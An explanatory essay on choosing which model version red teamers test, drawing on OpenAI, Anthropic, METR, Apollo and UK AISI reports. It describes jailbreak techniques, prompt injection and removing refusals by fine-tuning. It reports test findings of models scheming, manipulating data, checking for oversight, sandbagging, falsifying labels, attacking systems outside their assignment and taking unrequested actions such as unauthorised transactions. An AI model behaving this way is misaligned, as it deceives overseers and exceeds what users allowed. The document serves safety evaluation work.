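# Which version of an AI model red teamers should test, and how the goal of the testing decides it

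## What versions of a model a red team can be given

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a model or product behave harmfully, to find its flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which used it in the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers followed. OpenAI has worked with outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities "in an AI system".

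That definition doesn't specify which version of a system to test. A developer may have many copies of a model, saved at different points in training and with different safeguards, and one copy may answer a question that another refuses. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for future exercises, starting with which version of the model is being tested, which guardrails it already has, and which stage of its life cycle it has reached. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes the choice of version as one of four steps in planning a campaign, meaning a single red-teaming effort with a defined scope.

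A version of a model is a particular set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the safeguards switched on around it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with the models, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. If a red team reports only which weights it tested, readers can't tell which safeguards were on.

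### One model from pretraining to launch

Suppose a tester gives an imaginary language model the same request at every stage of its training, asking for a step-by-step protocol for growing a lethal virus. The stages are fairly standard. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, lists pretraining on general data, then "mid-training" to improve particular knowledge and skills, then post-training with worked examples and rewards.

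In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints. A snapshot from this stage continues documents and hasn't been trained to answer questions. Given the virus request, it may produce something like a protocol, but it may just as well produce more exam questions or a forum reply scolding whoever asked. To find out what the snapshot can do, the tester has to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer, which takes practice.

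Even such a snapshot may have safeguards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes experiments that added safety measures at different points of pretraining. In one set-up, generation stopped as soon as the model produced a marker for harmful text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's alignment improvements for that model extend back to the composition of the pretraining data.

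The next stage is instruction training, in which the developer trains the model on sample conversations and rewards good answers. The model then starts to answer requests. If this stage includes no safety training, a tester who asks for the protocol gets the best one the model can write, which may still contain mistakes. Real training often doesn't separate learning to help from learning to refuse, so developers sometimes have to build a special model for testers.

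In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for turning down dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for a dangerous protocol is refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training in which the model instead offers cautions, safer alternatives and whatever information the safety rules allow. Both kinds of training put the safeguard in the model's weights, which makes it a model-level mitigation. The tester now has to try jailbreaking the model by rewording the request, hiding it in a story or spreading it over many messages. Some of these attempts usually work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks. A mid-development version with only some of its safeguards in place is a partly mitigated model.

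The developer then adds safeguards outside the weights, called system-level mitigations. The most common is a classifier, a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. The tester's request may now never reach the main model, and a tester who sees only a blocking notice cannot tell whether the model would have refused on its own. Safety training and system-level mitigations can also address the same risk. OpenAI used both in deep research, a tool that browses the web, to counter prompt injection, in which text on a web page carries instructions that hijack the model. The *Deep Research System Card* describes safety training to make the model less susceptible, and a rule outside the model that stops it from opening web addresses it has made up, so that a hijacked model cannot leak private data by including it in an address.

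The release candidate is the version that the developer intends to launch, with all its planned safeguards on. Developers start testing before it is ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

The deployed system also includes tools, monitoring, and staff or software that can restrict an account. The virus request may trigger any combination of a refusal, a classifier and a warning flag on the tester's account. These protections may also differ between users. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk, so two people can ask Astra the same question and face different limits. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the website's safety instructions to the model improved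 its handling of harmful requests. A tester who connects through a programming interface without those instructions is testing a version with slightly weaker safeguards.

The terms for these versions are used inconsistently. "Base model" commonly means a model that has only been pretrained, but in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card it means the model run without its system-level safeguards. A "checkpoint" can have safeguards, although the word suggests an early, unprotected version. For example, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in adversarial testing, ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra.

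### Two different models called "pre-mitigation"

The most troublesome term is "pre-mitigation". OpenAI has used it in its official risk ratings. In the *o3-mini System Card*, for example, the company's safety advisers recommend a rating of medium risk for "OpenAI o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)". The term most naturally means a model from before the safeguards were added, but two quite different models fit that description.

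A red team can be given an early snapshot, saved before instruction training, or a helpful-only model, which has been fully trained to be useful and follow instructions but does not refuse. Both might respond to the virus request without objecting, but only the helpful-only model would respond well.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard that separates a pre-mitigation model from an early snapshot. A pre-mitigation model has no safety mitigations and refuses nothing, and it should be at least as capable as the model with safeguards on topics where refusal doesn't come into play. An early snapshot will usually fail the capability requirement. Ahmad and colleagues write that models without post-training tend to be harder to use and less helpful, and generally do not show the full extent of what the model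 could do. If a tester gets a useless virus protocol from an early snapshot, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but lack the training to set it out. Testers tell these apart through elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, which is harder with an early snapshot.

A developer can't always give a red team the model as it stood after instruction training and before refusal training, because that version may never have existed. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers use human feedback to reduce a model's harms while keeping it useful. People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If the same round of training rewards a clear answer about tax law and a refusal to discuss nerve gas, the model learns both at once, and no saved copy has finished learning to answer without having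 started learning to refuse. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the developer must then make a helpful-only model specially for evaluation. It could repeat the later training without the safety material, or train the refusals out of a trained model. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions without mitigations are non-standard, may not exist by default, and can need their own technical resources.

The term "helpful-only" describes the developer's aim and does not guarantee that a model never refuses. For its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, and it reports that the snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, which may well be right. Bowen and colleagues found worse cases. Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails",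 yet those models kept refusing. Anthropic called an earlier test model "low-refusal" without reporting its refusal rate.

The phrase "no safeguards" also needs careful reading. Anthropic uses it for Mythos 5.1 in one passage of the system card, where it seems to mean that the model lacked the blocking layer around its weights. The model still had its tendency to refuse, which is in the weights themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests at about the same rate as other recent Claude models, and it took several biology scores from the helpful-only snapshot because refusals could have lowered them.

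### What testers may do with the version they get

Which version a team receives is one decision. What the team may do to it is another, and the usual name for this is depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read what comes back, sometimes including its written-out reasoning. They see nothing of the machinery.
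- With grey-box access, testers get a limited view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their own.
- With white-box access, testers can see and change everything, including the activations (the model's internal state as it works) and the gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight).

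In their taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues put snapshots from training, helpful-only models and the ability to switch off the input and output classifiers under black-box access. This is right, even though a developer would be nervous about handing over a model without refusals, because the depth of access doesn't depend on how protected the version is. A tester who types the virus request into a helpful-only model and reads the reply has the shallowest access, even though no version is less protected. Deep access would let a researcher inspect every activation, which is possible even with the release candidate. The three access levels they go on to propose combine depth with how much the developer tells the testers, and give little guidance on which version to choose.

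The two decisions overlap on fine-tuning, which is a form of grey-box access and can remove refusals. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past the moderation on commercial fine-tuning services and restored unsafe behaviour. A team given a refusing model and permission to fine-tune it may therefore be able to make something close to a helpful-only model.

### What a campaign can be for

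Some campaigns look for risks that nobody has listed yet. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o's speech mode, where red teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Standard tests for such behavior are hard to write in advance.

Other red teams measure a known danger. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists work through catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time. These teams are trying to measure what the model can do, and refusals make that harder to see.

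A campaign can also attack the safeguards, which requires a version of the model that has them. Red teamers got past one DALL-E system's defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

Checking for deception or hidden aims is a newer purpose of red teaming. One worry is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of one check for this. The company drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Another Claude model then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Anthropic had these versions available because it tests a new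 model repeatedly during training.

Finally, a campaign can give outsiders grounds for trust. A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, and Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as a separate goal. They also list bringing in specialist knowledge, though that seems more like a means to the other goals. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

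Many campaigns pursue several of these purposes at once, and some never settle on any. In the exercises and research that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the purpose was often vague, and giving testers a broad brief did not reliably make them search widely. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

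## Choosing the version to fit the goal of the campaign

In their November 2024 white paper for OpenAI, Ahmad and colleagues argue that the version of a model given to a red team affects what testers find, so a developer should choose it with the goals of the campaign in mind.

Few people would disagree with that. The paper's table, which lists the advantages and disadvantages of four types of access, is more useful.

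### The four types of access

A team can start well before launch by testing a model or snapshot that has no mitigations. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this helps to show which abilities are beginning to appear, and the results may inform the earliest rounds of post-training. If chemists find that the model can provide more information about nerve agents than anyone expected, the developer still has all of post-training to respond. However, such a version performs weakly and takes extra work to produce. Testers also can't use it to judge how safe the product will be, because the product will have safeguards that it lacks.

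This row of the table groups the early snapshot with the helpful-only model, but the point about weak performance applies only to the snapshot. A developer reading quickly could wrongly conclude that testing without safeguards always understates a model's abilities.

A pre-launch model with partial mitigations lets testers attack the refusals the developer has trained in so far and see the abilities that post-training adds. The results can inform further post-training and the first designs for system-level safeguards. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request made outright but answers when a tester spreads it over ten messages. At this stage, the developer can still choose whether to train the model further or build a classifier that reads whole conversations. The only disadvantage the table lists is that this version doesn't have the product's safety profile. An attack that works on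 it may fail after launch.

Closer to launch, the developer can offer a model with safeguards both in the weights and around them, so testers can attack some of the classifiers as well as the refusals. This version may still lack policy enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to abuse. If a tester finds a working jailbreak on the four-hundredth attempt, the vulnerability is real, but an ordinary user might have lost their account long before finding it.

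After launch, testers can use the full deployed system, including any connections to outside tools. Ahmad and colleagues write that this version fully represents the safety profile in production, which is slightly too strong because they also note that production systems change often. A test in March may not describe the product in June. The drawback they list is that users have the model before the testers report on it.

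Versions further down the table are closer to the product and leave the developer less time to act on what testers find. The table therefore lists informing the developer's work as an advantage only for models with no mitigations or partial ones. It omits deeper access to a model's internals because Ahmad and colleagues consider that more useful for other kinds of risk assessment.

### When an early finding goes out of date

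Ahmad and colleagues warn that testing a model before its safeguards are on may produce information that nobody can act on, because changes to the system will make the results obsolete. The later system may have new safeguards or be more capable.

Safeguards added after testing mostly lead to wasted effort. If testers spend a week showing that an unprotected snapshot will write phishing emails, and the developer was always going to train the model to refuse, their report changes nothing. Capability added after testing is more worrying because the outdated result is reassuring. Testers might report that a snapshot can't break into a simple server, and the developer might rely on this when the final model can. OpenAI (2024) saw such a jump in o1-preview, an early model in its o1 family, which reasons at length before answering. A near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking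 challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%.

A problem found in an early version is still useful to know about if the developer's existing plans would not have fixed it. New risks are the clearest case, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest testing early versions without mitigations for open-ended discovery. They also suggest using these versions to measure a model's underlying level of risk, which helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

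Early testing can't replace later testing, however. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a blog post released with the white paper, cautions that tests on an unmitigated model may not reveal gaps in the planned mitigations. Red teamers may therefore test several versions during a campaign, as they did with o1.

### Several snapshots of o1

The o1 campaign ran from early August to mid-September 2024. OpenAI gave its red teamers snapshots of the model "at different stages of training and mitigation maturity". The red teamers covered natural sciences, deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developer's aims), cybersecurity, attack planning and content policy.

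People wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI then re-ran those prompts on o1-preview, which resisted them better than the earlier versions in most categories, and generally better than GPT-4o. Re-running old attacks is an easy way to carry work over from one snapshot to the next, and OpenAI still does this. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated jailbreaks from previous testing periods to check that they no longer worked.

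The method favours the newer model, though, because nobody shaped the old prompts around its weaknesses. Automated attacks on o1 did much better. They took requests that the model had refused and repeatedly reworked them until it answered. OpenAI reports that o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, put the models in toy settings where the instructions pushed them strongly towards one goal. Each model then came across a file showing that its developers wanted something else. Depending on the variant, it found evidence either that the developers would deploy it only if it complied with their goals or that it was already in use with little oversight.

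o1-preview sometimes went along with the developers during testing in order to pursue its own goal later, and it sometimes manipulated data to make its actions look better aligned. An earlier version with less safety training searched its file system for signs of oversight before acting on its goal. OpenAI attributes the file search to the earlier version, so a reader knows not to count it as a finding about the launched model. The main text of the system card muddies this a little by printing the same sample transcript for the manipulated data and for the file search, apparently by mistake.

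When testers receive a series of versions, the most important one tends to come last, when there is least time to study it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, received an early o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. Its testing ended on 9 September, so it had about a week with the version closest to launch. On METR's autonomous tasks, neither o1-mini nor o1-preview beat the best public model of the time. But METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because a small amount of work on the software around the models had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

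### Where the voice and image findings came from

The two best-known findings in the white paper are harder to trace to a version. The testers who beat DALL-E's defences with visual synonyms had a pre-launch version with at least some safeguards on, since Ahmad and colleagues describe the defences as already existing. They don't specify whether those safeguards were in the model or around it. The finding depends on the safeguards, because a tester with an unfiltered image model could ask for the picture directly, without needing a synonym.

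Ahmad and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4o the testers were using when it imitated users' voices. It must have had working speech input and output, because a text-only version couldn't have shown the problem, but a reader can't tell whether it had no safeguards, some or all of them. If the testers had an early version, the case would support early access as a way of discovering new risks. It would count against early access if they had something close to the finished product.

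OpenAI used the red-teaming data from the voice finding to develop both mitigations and tests. The tests detect when the model departs from its preset voice and can run on every later version, so the finding remains useful beyond the version it came from.

Open-ended red teaming of DALL-E 3 similarly exposed gaps in the protections against self-harm images, jailbreaks for sexual content and images likely to spread misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts from the testers' own, then checked whether the language model that writes requests for DALL-E 3 refused the bad ones or reworded them sufficiently. That language model provides part of the protection, so a team with access only to the image generator couldn't have tested that part. Ahmad and colleagues don't identify the DALL-E 3 version either.

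The paper lists the model and system versions tested, and when they were tested, among the details a developer might choose to publish. Publishing these details should be routine, given how much of the paper's argument depends on them.

### What OpenAI gives outside testers in 2026

OpenAI now often gives outside testers a version with refusals and a version without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. METR also had access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

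SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol over its testing period. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and the "railfree" version of that checkpoint, which is a helpful-only model that also runs without system-level guardrails. The phrase "was stated to be" suggests that SecureBio was relying on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was representative.

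The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo also tested the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has sections on their work, covering alignment, monitorability and sandbagging. Unlike METR, Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so when it later measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested, it had to compare it with the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI gave SecureBio four versions of Astra: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test, excluding questions it refused. SecureBio used the helpful-only checkpoint to test whether agents can reproduce published biological AI models. That checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Astra results come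 from different versions, which matters when comparing them.

Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks on the safeguards-enabled checkpoint had an estimated success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. It had access for three days and could see the chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra explicitly showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

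OpenAI doesn't name the version in its summaries of UK AISI's alignment tests or of the hacking tests by Irregular, an AI security company, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. For example, UK AISI found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing, with up to 80% absent on long simulated cyberattacks. It warned that this could undermine monitoring if it also happened in deployment. Only OpenAI could know whether the fault was in the product or only in the version tested.

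This mostly follows the white paper's advice to give different specialists versions that fit their questions. The main change since 2024 is pairing a launch candidate with a helpful-only version, which doesn't really fit the four-row table.

### An invented campaign of twenty working days

The following campaign is invented. A developer is about to launch a model that can browse the web. It has hired a red team for twenty working days, a figure borrowed from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has three goals: to discover unknown risks of the browsing feature, to measure the most help that the model could give someone in biology, and to find gaps in the safeguards before launch. The team is small and can only work on one version at a time. It divides the days like this:

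| Days | Version | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Partly mitigated model with browsing connected and classifiers off | Explore the browsing feature with open-ended instructions |
| 7–11 | Helpful-only model made from the newest weights, with classifiers off | Measure how much the model can help in biology |
| 12–18 | Release candidate with all planned safeguards | Attack the refusals, classifiers and other safeguards |
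| 19–20 | Final weights with the launch safeguards | Repeat the attacks that worked and check for new abilities |

The testers start with browsing because fixing a problem there may require more training. A raw snapshot would be a poor choice because it may not follow instructions well enough to use a browser. They work through the product's own interface, which Ahmad and colleagues recommend as a way to approximate real use. They also need to know which standing instructions the model has. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time when it had instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, and 38.0% of the time when it didn't.

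On day 4, a tester asks the model to compare hotel prices, and it signs her up for a loyalty scheme to get a discount. Nobody had thought to test for this. The developer adds training examples in which the model asks before joining anything.

The biologists then spend five days with the helpful-only model. They find that it can diagnose a failed virus culture well enough to save an expert several days. The developer learns from this that its biology safeguards matter a great deal. On day 15, a tester working with the release candidate discovers that the classifier blocks a dangerous biology question in English but not in Welsh. The developer retrains the classifier.

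The final weights arrive on day 19. The Welsh question no longer gets through. The loyalty-scheme problem had disappeared from the release candidate, but it is back because a last round of training to make the model more persistent undid the fix. The team also runs some harmless biology questions that the model has no reason to refuse. If the scores had jumped, the measurements from days 7 to 11 would be out of date, and two days wouldn't be enough to repeat them. The developer would have to delay the launch or accept that it didn't know how capable the model was.

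If the developer had spent all twenty days on the partly mitigated model, the team would have found the loyalty-scheme problem and probably much else about browsing. It would have missed the Welsh gap, because that version had no classifier to get past, and refusals would have made the biology results harder to interpret.

Twenty days with the helpful-only model would have produced excellent biology measurements and a long list of bad things the model will do in a browser if asked. The product would refuse many of those requests, but the team could not have told which. The team would also have missed the Welsh gap.

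The release candidate is probably the best single choice. A team that spent twenty days on it would have found the gap and perhaps the loyalty scheme, though with less time left for retraining. But the team would have learned little about the model's limits in biology, because most of the relevant questions would have ended in a refusal or a block. If someone found a new jailbreak a month after launch, the developer wouldn't know how much harm it could do. With any of the three choices, the team would also have missed the return of the loyalty-scheme problem in the final weights.

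Splitting the time, however, leaves less for each part of the testing. METR couldn't establish the limits of o1-preview in about a week, and five days of biology testing may likewise establish only a lower bound on what the model can do. A larger team could work on several versions at once, but Ahmad and colleagues say external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and some developers can't afford a larger team.

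### Goals that compete, and who sets them

The invented plan gives six days to browsing and five to biology, and nothing in the white paper could show that this split is right. Ahmad and colleagues call their types of access "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and conclude that the best design depends on the needs of the model or system. The table matches versions to goals one at a time. If the browsing team finds something alarming on day 6 and wants three more days, the developer can't use the table to decide whether to take them from biology.

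One reasonable rule would be to protect the tests for harms that are hardest to undo. A developer can patch a browsing fault after launch, though some users will already have been affected, but it can't take back help that someone has used to make a pathogen. Under this rule, the biologists keep their five days. Another developer might think the browsing fault is far more likely to hurt someone and decide the other way. The advice to fit the version to the goal is compatible with both decisions, so it is hard to disagree with but offers limited guidance.

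A developer that follows the advice to fit the version to the goal can't cite tests of an unmitigated snapshot as evidence that its safeguards are sound. It also can't measure a model's full abilities in biology by counting how often the release candidate refuses.

A more serious problem is that the developer usually sets the goal. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the early results and the details of the model's development. That's a good practical reason. But if the goal decides the version, setting the goal gives the developer a lot of control over what testers can find. A company that didn't want evidence of its model's skill in biology could define the campaign as a test of its safeguards, which would give it a respectable reason for never providing a helpful-only version.

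Developers have an interest in the outcome. Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises. All six found risky or problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They point out that an internal team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team might recommend it but often can't enforce it. The developer may also control what the outside team publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information.

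Ahmad and colleagues reply that outside experts can change the scope. Internal teams set the first priorities, and red teamers then narrow or broaden them based on their expertise and what they find. The paper lists suggested questions for each area of testing, with a note that red teamers should help to shape them.

UK AISI's work on Astra shows that outside testers with their own question can find behaviour that the developer's test didn't detect. OpenAI had tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment during very hard hacking tasks, and recorded no such attacks. UK AISI designed a different test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. In its simulations, Astra carried out this kind of attack in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.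 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected the model's behaviour.

The reply is weaker on the choice of version. Ahmad and colleagues describe outsiders as shaping the areas of testing, but not as choosing which model to test or how long to keep it. In their list of steps, the developer assembles the red team before deciding on versions, so the developer could easily ask the team what it needs. A biologist who can add new questions but can't ask for a helpful-only model will still get refusals to most of them.

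Ahmad and colleagues accept that the developer's judgement isn't enough by itself, and conclude that red teaming must be paired with externally set thresholds and practices that hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. If an outside body required a developer to show how much help its model could give in biology, the developer could no longer avoid the question by choosing a different goal, and would have to provide a version that let red teamers measure this.

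## The case for testing a model that does not refuse

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about each stage of creating a biological threat. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss scored 0.0 on this test because it refused to answer. A model that knew nothing about pathogens would have scored the same. Human experts score about 20%. OpenAI then trained a copy of gpt-oss to comply with such requests and to do better at biology, and the copy scored higher than the experts.

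### The worst-case argument

When a model refuses a request, testers don't learn how well it could have answered. Safeguards can fail after launch, and the harm that follows depends on what the model can do. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs an estimate of what it could do without safeguards.

In a 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI list several ways safeguards can fail. Users can jailbreak the model. Customers can train the refusals away through a fine-tuning service, and at the time Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the data. Thieves or insiders can take the weights, and if the developer keeps an unprotected copy for research, that copy is even more useful to them.

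Some attackers can avoid having to defeat the safeguards by splitting a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless and putting the answers together themselves. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to estimate a rough upper limit on what someone could get by this method or by jailbreaking.

The developer may also relax the safeguards itself, as Anthropic does for the vetted users of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic tested only Fable 5.1, the public version, it would not know what those users can do.

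The case for testing a model that does not refuse is strongest when the test finds no dangerous capability. If a model that refuses nothing still can't help someone make a pathogen, then jailbreaking a version that does refuse won't help them either. Bowen and colleagues call this an "inability argument", a term from the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. If the model can help, the developer learns how much depends on its safeguards, but not whether they are good enough.

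The inability argument then depends on how hard the testers tried. Failing to get a dangerous answer in a week doesn't prove that nobody could get one in a year. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating any measured ability as a lower bound and adding a safety margin. That is sensible, but it weakens the argument a good deal, because nobody knows how large the margin should be.

### How to make and check a helpful-only model

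Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of a nearly finished gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded kind more likely, and they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. After mild adjustments to the training settings, the copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

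Bowen and colleagues did the same with far fewer resources. They wrote detailed answers to 55 harmful requests and fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama 3 models on them, using a low-compute method that trains a small number of added weights. The models' scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions hardly changed.

Developers can check such a model by making dangerous requests and counting the refusals, but the count depends heavily on the requests. After fine-tuning, the refusal rate of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 69% to 5% on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, but only from 64% to 21% on 39 open-ended questions about dangerous chemistry. A developer that had checked only AdvBench might have called this a helpful-only model and then underestimated its ability in chemistry. It therefore makes sense to count refusals in the field that the testers are about to measure. Someone should also read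 a sample of the answers, because Bowen and colleagues detected refusals with an automated grader and found some inconsistencies in its results.

The developer also needs to compare the copy with the original on harmless tasks, in case the extra training has damaged the copy. If the copy has become worse at ordinary chemistry, a poor score on nerve agents may reflect only that damage.

A model can pass both checks and still withhold details. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that about 2% of the helpful-only model's reasoning transcripts on one influenza task included a plan to give a less detailed answer. A count of refusals wouldn't include such answers. The effect on the average score was probably small, but testers could notice the problem only because they had the model's written reasoning. From the answers alone, they might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

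### Adler's proposal

A helpful-only model will attempt a dangerous task, but its developer may not have trained it to do that task well. An attacker with money and stolen weights could give it that training. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should therefore fine-tune a copy of the model to be as good as possible at each dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those copies. Without them, he says, companies underestimate the risks of their models.

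According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was keeping the commitment. He suggests that companies unwilling to go so far could still make smaller improvements.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, apparently OpenAI's, under which the developer aims to measure the full ability that an attacker could extract from the model it plans to launch. The developer tests with the model's most capable settings, a version with a negligible refusal rate, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It also adjusts the testing to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release.

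This is narrower than Adler's proposal. A developer that keeps its weights private could reasonably read the policy as letting it skip the fine-tuning. Adler would want the fine-tuning anyway, and he has a good reason, since the weights could be stolen.

One reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at launch, because people keep inventing better scaffolds for years afterwards. Someone who replied mostly agreed, but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Testing these in-house versions seems to me the easiest part of the proposal to defend, since the company has already paid for the training.

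Another reader, who says he helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled thinking that they would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of them. That's too strong in general, because a weak test can still reveal a danger. But it is fair when a weak test finds nothing and a company cites the result as proof of safety.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

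Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did roughly what Adler asks for. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's own training system to train a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

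For biology, OpenAI's researchers combined gpt-oss's anti-refusal training with practice at browsing the web and answering specialist questions. The model was especially weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the helpful-only o3, which OpenAI rated below "High" risk. A model is rated "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On a set of outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, an open-weight model that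 was already available.

The cybersecurity results were less dramatic. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges slightly improved its score on a separate professional-level set, but the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, no version could complete any of the harder exercises, which simulate attacks on a whole network. The model mostly failed for reasons that weren't specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

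OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after the fine-tuning. The company released the weights.

The study supports removing refusals more strongly than it supports Adler's more expensive proposal. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. A developer could have got much of the benefit from a helpful-only model with a good web browser. In cybersecurity, the specialist training added almost nothing.

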